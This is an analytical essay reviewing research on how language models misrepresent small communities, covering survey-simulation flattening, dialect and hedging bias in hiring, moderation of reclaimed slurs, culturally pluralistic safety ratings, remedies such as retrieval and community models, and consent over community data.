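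In many cases, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to the group's own answers. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. The effect was strongest for a few identities, including non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. A local tester could do the same by asking people from South Uist to answer as if they lived on Benbecula, then checking whether the model's answers are closer to these imitations or to the answers of Benbecula residents.

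The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 responses to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five answer categories. Raising the temperature didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn to predict likely text, and think newer models will have the same problem. This explanation is doubtful, because a model that predicted text perfectly would give each answer as often as it appeared in similar text, so its answers would be as varied as its sources. Those sources may be less varied than the group, and the later training that turns a model into an assistant probably narrows the answers further.

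The prediction has held up better. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, had GPT-6.1-Sol answer 14 political questions as individual Americans. The spread of opinion within each party was only 41% of the spread among real people, and party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among real people. The model answered all 14 questions at once, which may have made each simulated person too consistent, but two open models that answered the questions separately also exaggerated the effect of party.

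Adding randomness is a poor way to make simulated people's answers vary realistically. When Bang and colleagues used a higher temperature, personal backstories or instructions to hold mixed views, the answers looked more varied mainly because each simulated person answered inconsistently. With Qwen3.8-27B, the simulated people's answers were only 33 to 59% as stable as real people's answers over ten days. A tester should therefore ask each simulated person the same questions twice before treating the variety as realistic.

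More personal detail may not help much either. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measured how a person's answers to particular questions consistently differ from what the average answer and that person's general tendency would predict. The person's earlier answers recovered 58% of this variation, while a model given a full description of the person recovered 9%.

Models may also emphasise the wrong parts of a culture. *Cultural Authenticity* (van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) compared what people in nine countries considered important in their culture with what three models described. The models' errors correlated at over .97, but this may overstate how much bias they share, because all three were compared with the same human figures. Architecture and physical spaces made up 45% of the topics in those figures on average, so models that covered the topics more evenly would all appear to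 make the same large error.

The tester's wording can also cause flattening. Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming a country made a model's stories about it more alike and more stereotyped. A similar effect may explain some of the consensus inflation that Pothugunta and Lalor found. Naming the community is therefore a good way to recover a fact, but a poor way to measure how varied a model's picture of its members is.

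### Food and currency in 170 countries

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked for flattening in how models relate countries. It covered eight models, nine subjects and 170 countries. For each subject, the researchers asked each model the same question about every country and recorded the probability of each possible answer. They then built a table of how similar the answers were for each pair of countries.

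Two numbers summarise the table. *Effective rank* estimates how many distinct patterns it contains. In its standard form, it is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where each *p* is one eigenvalue's share of the total. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4, but if one pattern has 97% of the total and three others have 1% each, it is only about 1.2. The *spectral gap ratio* measures how far countries share the same pattern, much as the ratio of eigenvalues in the single-factor test does for people.

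MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, gives these examples of how the two numbers should combine.

| Subject | Distinct patterns | Similarity between countries |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Few | High |
| Currency | Many | Low |
| Food | Many | High, with regional clusters |
| Religion | Few | Low, with separate blocks |

All eight models put food in the same category as currency, as if neighbouring countries' dishes were no more alike than their money. The researchers conclude that models learn national foods as separate, stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that countries share.

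The human ratings only partly support this conclusion. Eighty people, five from each of 16 world regions, ranked the nine subjects by how much they expected answers to differ between countries. They too put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, but they put convenience foods near the common end. A ranking also can't show whether countries form regional clusters, which is the main way food is supposed to differ from currency.

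The study tested models only in English and included only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. The largest commercial models might do better, but size didn't help among the models tested, where Llama 8B beat Llama 70B. The study also treats each country as a unit, so it can't show whether a model distinguishes Benbecula from South Uist.

### What answers can show about internal knowledge

A model's internal values sometimes contain information that is missing from its answers. Chelombitko and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads these values, to identify which mythology a name came from, and it was right 79% of the time on average. The models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time, but supplied it without options only 26% of the time. The researchers conclude that models represent the differences between cultures but lose them when producing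 an answer.

A simpler explanation is that the three tasks require different knowledge. The probe only had to classify names by culture, and a classifier that used spelling alone could do this correctly 60% of the time. The ten multiple-choice options all came from different mythologies, so a model could pick the only Finnish-looking name without having learned who the Finnish sky god was. Similarly, a person can recognise "Poll na Crann" as Gaelic without knowing which beach it refers to. A better multiple-choice test would have the model match ten real nicknames from Benbecula to their beaches.

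Changing a model's internal values gives stronger evidence than reading them. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated how naming a country in the prompt changed these values in Gemma 2 9B, then added that difference while the model answered prompts that didn't name one. This raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to between 67% and 80%. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that a similar technique brought out rarer cultural concepts. The models must already have held some of this information, because the prompts didn't contain it.

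Other evidence suggests that some information is lost earlier. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (2026) compared recipes written by people and models, and found that cultural differences faded in the models' middle layers and only partly returned in later ones. Where the loss occurs may depend on the task.

A model's answers alone can't show why it fails to produce a piece of local knowledge. If the model repeatedly gives a nickname that outsiders rarely guess, it must hold the name in some usable form. If it never gives the name, training may have left no trace of it or only a faint one, or something may block the name when the model answers. All three would produce the same wrong answers. Similarly, nearly identical answers about a group show how the model presents that group, but not whether it holds a more varied picture internally.

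Suppose a model names 10 of an island's 40 beaches when asked plainly, and 18 when the tester mentions the island and allows time to reason. The same help raises the average score of people from neighbouring South Uist from 8 to 10, which suggests that the hints alone add about two correct answers. The tester can reasonably say that about six of the model's original errors were failures to access knowledge it had. Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation for the 22 beaches the model still can't name, but not the only possible one.

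## Serving and aligning models for small communities

A model that can't name 22 of Benbecula's beaches does little harm in most conversations, but its mistakes matter more when it screens job applicants, moderates posts or helps decide what counts as unsafe. Some of the errors researchers have measured in these tasks come from not knowing a community's language. In other cases, the model interprets the words correctly but still rates the writer lower, so teaching it more about the community may not help.

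### Lower ratings for the same content

Kharchenko and colleagues tested whether models penalise job candidates for hedging (using phrases such as "I think" or "perhaps"). For each of 100 interview questions, they prepared a hedged answer and a confident one with the same content. Seven models scored the answers on a five-point scale, and the confident answers averaged 3.276 and the hedged ones 2.610. According to the abstract, hedged answers scored 25.6% lower, but the difference between these averages is about 20%. (The confident score is about 25.5% higher than the hedged one, which may explain the mistake.) The experiment's software set the threshold for advancing at 3, so the average confident candidate would pass and the average hedged one would fail.

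The paper treats hedging as a sign of gender, citing a study of interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. That is a difference of only 9%, while the experiment compared hedged answers with unhedged ones. The gap in penalty between a typical woman and a typical man would therefore be much smaller than the one the experiment measured. People from a community where hedging is ordinary politeness could be penalized far more. The models tested were smaller than the leading commercial ones, and attempts to correct the bias had mixed results.

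Dialect is usually a stronger clue to a speaker's background than hedging is. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy". The researchers asked the models what each writer was like, without mentioning race.

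The models linked the dialect to adjectives more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments since 1933. When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive stereotypes. Human feedback during training had apparently changed these models' output about race but not their associations with the dialect. The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect.

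Newer models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, on 15 short introductions and 20 messages, each written in both varieties. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each text. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English.

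| Question | Average change | Models showing a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message angry? | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Is the message toxic? | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

Many people use "professional" to mean "in standard English", which may explain part of the first gap. The gap in hireability is harder to excuse, because the two introductions contained the same information. In a separate experiment, all 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names. An employer who checked a model only by changing the names on applications would therefore miss the problem.

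The way an employer uses a model can make its dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair containing two dialect versions, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking applicants, although further Llama models didn't show this consistently. Naming the dialect in the prompt also increased the bias, so helping a model recognise a dialect may not make it treat speakers more fairly. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap on some traits, but less reliably when the tweets appeared side by side.

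Models may associate a dialect with negative traits partly because their training data contains little of it. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured how likely ten open models were to describe a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate with words such as "lazy". African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both made negative words more likely overall, while standard Nigerian English made them less likely. The varieties the models predicted worst had the most negative associations, with a correlation of .923.

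But that correlation comes from the averages for just four varieties of English, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The effects were also only modestly larger than those from changing "the person who likes red" to "the person who likes blue". Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. Low exposure may contribute to dialect bias, but this study doesn't establish that it does.

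### Moderation that misreads a group

A moderator who doesn't understand a group's language can miss a threat or remove a harmless post. In an example from de Kock and colleagues, Llama 3.3 translated "roping", which means suicide on the Incels forum, as forming romantic relationships. A moderation system that relied on this translation would miss a user at risk of suicide.

The opposite mistake is common with reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts containing slurs against Black people, gay people or women. Twenty-one members of these communities said whether they would want each post reported as hate speech, first imagining that its author belonged to the group and then that the author was an outsider.

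The researchers compared members' answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool. For the slur against Black people, the tool's score differed from the share of members who would report the post by an average of .42 when the post's author was Black and .14 when the author was an outsider. In effect, the tool treated everyone who used the word as an outsider. One post it misjudged paraphrased lyrics by the rapper Noname.

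Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight newer systems, including GPT-4o and several models built for moderation, on the same posts. They measured agreement with the members' majority vote using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overall scores ranged from −.10 to .30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its makers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots.

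Chance and Chang conclude that the systems do worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. But the majority vote is a poor answer key here, because the community members barely agreed. On whether a slur was reclaimed, their agreement (where 0 is chance) was .21 for the slur against women, .10 for the one against gay people and −.03 for the one against Black people. The systems' agreement with the majority followed roughly the same order. If six people agree no more often than chance, their majority vote is close to arbitrary, and another member of the community would probably fail to match it too. WildGuard still clearly failed, because it labeled every one of these posts harmful, which no plausible answer key would do.

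Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory language to the prompt helped some models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved mainly because it became more lenient towards all posts, including the derogatory ones. Even with these definitions, a model still has to work out who is speaking and to whom, and a single post often doesn't contain that information.

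### Who decides what is unsafe

Developers use people's ratings to teach models what is unsafe, so the choice of raters affects everyone who uses the model. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, Google DeepMind, ICML 2026) describes a search for datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. Only eight of 1,062 candidate records qualified.

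The researchers divided raters into four groups using two scales based on the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe. For each group, they estimated H, the probability that a majority of its members would call the item unsafe, and then calculated

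S = H for one group × (1 − H) for each of the other groups

An item counts as sensitive if S is above .5 for one group. For example, one post called the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. H is about .002 for the first group and .98 for the second, so S is about .98.

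About 10% of the items that had enough ratings were culturally sensitive, though the paper's conclusion incorrectly describes this as 10% of unsafe items. A developer who left out the group that objected would probably label these items safe. In the four largest datasets used for this calculation, the rate ranged from 10.9% to 13.9%. With a stricter threshold of .7 for S, the overall rate falls to about 3%.

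Some of the 10% may also be due to chance. Suppose two groups have three raters each, and every rater is equally likely to call an item safe or unsafe. The groups don't differ, but S will still exceed .5 for one of them 22% of the time. Most real items divide people less evenly, so the share of false alarms is probably much lower. Shuffling the raters between groups and repeating the calculation would show how much lower.

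The study also tested whether models could replace the missing raters by predicting each group's verdict. It used two models trained on the ratings, along with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. On the one dataset in this test that covered all four groups, they didn't consistently beat labeling everything unsafe. A trained model was somewhat better at picking out sensitive items for people to check, with an F1 score of .72. Marking every item as sensitive would have scored about .67, so using the model would save only a little human effort.

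Saakyan and colleagues have good evidence that a rater's country matters, but country is a crude guide to what a person thinks. Across the eight datasets, dividing countries into finer cultural zones accounted for only about 5% of the consistent differences between raters. Most of those differences were between people from the same zone. These groups are also too large to represent a small community, whose members would be a tiny fraction of any group.

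### Comparing the remedies

Developers have several ways to make a model more useful to a small community, and they differ most in how much text they need.

| Remedy | Evidence | What the community must supply | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents supplied with the question | Strong if they contain the answer | A few accurate pages | Keeping them up to date |
| Further training | Good for behaviour, weak for rare facts | Many posts or checked examples | Retraining when things change |
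| Small community models joined to a large one | Gains on tests of varied viewpoints | Enough representative text to train a model | Running several models at once |
| Admitting ignorance and asking | Sound in principle, with little direct testing | Someone who can answer | The user's time |

For facts and vocabulary, supplying documents is the best first step. Giving a model a list of 100 real restaurants nearly stopped it from inventing restaurants, and ten sample posts doubled the share of Incels terms that Llama 3.3 could define. But the documents have to contain the answer. Dictionary entries for similar words hardly helped with the Mainz dialect, and web search made GPT-4.1 worse on the county questions that Gao and colleagues wrote. A list of Benbecula's 40 beaches would fit on two pages, and a resident could correct it in an afternoon.

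Further training can affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. In *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on pairs of better and worse responses to questions involving local norms and laws. The resulting model outperformed GPT-4o on all three of their measures, and its win rate with human evaluators around the world was nearly 20% higher.

Teaching rare facts this way is harder. De Kock and colleagues used millions of forum posts, far more than most small communities could supply, and got only a modest improvement in classifying posts. A model trained on only two mentions of a beach's nickname may well not retain it. Correcting a mistake in a document is also much easier than correcting one that a model has learned.

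*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system in which a large model works with several small ones, each trained on text that represents a particular community. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which uses the system for comparison, explains that the large model can summarise the small models' responses, choose one response to guide its answer, or combine the small models' probabilities for each possible next word.

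The right method depends on the question. Suppose the Benbecula model gives a beach's correct local name a probability of .9, and models for two other islands each give it .05. Weighting the three equally would lower the probability to .33, so the system should use the Benbecula model alone. If the question is how people across the islands feel about tourists, it makes sense to include all three.

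Adding a few small models to one with hundreds of billions of parameters requires relatively little extra computing power. A community could also keep its own model and withdraw it later. Finding representative text is harder, because a model trained on a village's Facebook group would mostly reflect the views of the people who post there.

A model that lacks the answer can also say so. How sure it should be before answering depends on the cost of a mistake. If a right answer is worth one point, a wrong one costs three, and "I don't know" scores zero, a model that is right with probability *p* gains on average by answering when

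*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0

This means answering only when *p* is above .75. A coastguard searching for a casualty should set a much higher threshold than a tourist choosing somewhere to eat. But models aren't always good at judging what they know. In the county test, GPT-4o declined to answer many of the numerical questions and still got most of the others wrong.

Asking a clarifying question works best when the model has the knowledge but the prompt doesn't make clear which community the user means. A question such as "Are you asking about the north or the south of the island?" takes a few seconds and could prevent a wrong answer. If a beach's local nickname wasn't in the training data, the model can ask the user for it but can't check the reply.

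None of these remedies is likely to stop a model from marking applicants down for their dialect. An employer can test for that by giving the model the same application in two dialects, separately and side by side. If the ratings differ, the employer shouldn't use the model to rank people.

### Knowing a norm and following it

Many Presbyterians on the Isle of Lewis don't hang out washing on a Sunday. A model that knows this can help a visitor avoid giving offence. If a resident asks whether hanging out washing on a Sunday is wrong, the model has to do more than report what the neighbours think. An answer key based on local consensus might establish that most people disapprove, but not that they are right to or that the model should agree with them.

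*Whose Truth?* (Janowicz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines alignment as making AI systems behave according to society's norms and values. This definition does not specify which society's norms a model should follow when they differ from place to place.

There is a good case for following a community's norms by default. A model that ignores them will usually follow the norms of a larger group that had more influence on its training instead. Members also have to live with the results, and they often know things that outsiders don't. For example, a rule against digging in a particular dune may look like superstition to a stranger but protect an old burial ground. People also shouldn't have to defend their ordinary customs to get help with tasks such as writing a wedding speech.

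The case for limits is strongest when a norm harms people who had no say in it. Members of the Incels forum share a vocabulary, and a tester could probably also find a consensus among them about women. A model needs to understand those beliefs to moderate the forum, but it shouldn't adopt them. Even harmless groups can agree on a stereotype, as Americans did in the quiz about aging.

*Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, a survey by Shetty, Naseem and colleagues, describes the field's aim as reflecting diverse values while keeping to ethical standards and safety rules. Critics could fairly object to long lists of such rules, because a company far from the community will usually write them. The objection is much weaker against a short list that covers serious harm and leaves manners, food, humour and most of daily life to the community.

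### People who disagree with their own community

If 80% of Benbecula's 1,300 residents support a custom, about 260 people don't. In such a small place, a dissenter may find it hard to raise the subject with neighbours and may ask a model instead. A model that only repeats the majority's view would be of little use to this person.

Two posts from the DeepMind study show how hard it can be to protect dissenters. Removing the post about the Catholic Church would satisfy the raters who found it offensive, but it would also silence Catholics who have the same complaint about their church. The other post praises Uganda for fighting "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it harmful, compared with one of five from secular countries more concerned with survival. Following the second group's judgment would leave the post up for gay people in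 those countries to read.

Saakyan and colleagues would count both posts as unsafe content that a developer could miss, since one group objects to each. That seems right for the post about Uganda but much less clear for the complaint about a powerful church. The ratings show who objects, but a developer still has to decide whether the objection justifies removing the post.

Consensus methods can also make dissenters harder to see. They give less weight to people who often disagree with the majority, and tests for subgroups can find a faction with its own answers but not a lone dissenter. Chance and colleagues kept every annotator's answers instead of choosing a correct one, so the disagreement is visible. The annotators judged whether slurs in posts were reclaimed, and they all agreed on only 11 to 13% of the posts. Any single label for the rest would have contradicted at least one member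 of the community.

A reasonable policy is to use the community's answers for names and word meanings, and to describe customs along with any important disagreement about them. When someone asks for moral advice, the model can explain what most people there believe and then discuss the question on its merits, as it would with anyone else. This won't satisfy people who think a model should defend their community's values, but it avoids telling dissenters that the majority's opinion settles the question.

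### Consent and control over data

Some communities want outsiders to understand them. The residents who tell the coastguard their nicknames for beaches may be easier to rescue, and people who want to preserve the Mainz dialect would presumably welcome a model that spoke it.

Other groups rely on being hard to understand. When sex between men was illegal in Britain, some gay men used a slang called Polari to talk in public without giving themselves away. In the 1960s, a BBC radio comedy made some of its words familiar to millions of listeners. A language model that could explain such a code to anyone who asked, including the police, would make the code useless much faster than a radio show could.

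Extremists want secrecy too, but their wish deserves less weight because other people may be in danger. Giving everyone a tool for reading a forum still creates risks. De Kock and colleagues share their data and models only with verified researchers who request them. Before teaching a model a group's private language, a developer should ask who could be harmed and who could be protected if outsiders understood it.

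It is often unclear who can give permission. A resident can agree to share a personal story, but a beach's nickname belongs to everyone who uses it. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's 2019 CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) address this problem for Indigenous peoples. They treat a people as having rights over data about it, in addition to the rights of each person. A hobby forum doesn't have the same history or claim to self-government, but its members can still expect a say in how a company uses their conversations.

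Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition from community recordings and kept control of them. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people produced more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku's licence for the recordings, based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, requires any use of them to benefit Māori.

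Most small communities would struggle to repeat this, because they have no broadcaster with technical staff and the reputation to persuade thousands of people to take part. A community that controls one collection also doesn't control everything else online. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recogniser released in 2022, on web audio that included Māori, and a licence on Te Hiku's recordings could not prevent that.

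The main argument against withholding data is that exclusion can also harm a community. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that African American English appears in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often give standard English higher scores. The dialect's speakers didn't choose this exclusion, and a model trained on so little of their dialect is likely to serve them worse. If a community's leaders keep its language out of training data, members who wanted better speech recognition or translation will bear some of the harm.

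Permission doesn't have to cover every use. Residents of Benbecula could let a model look up beach names in a list that a local trust maintains, but forbid the model's developer to train on it. They could leave out any names they want to keep private and remove others later. This would depend on the developer honouring the agreement, which residents could not easily check. They would still have more control than if they posted the list on the open web, where anyone could copy it.
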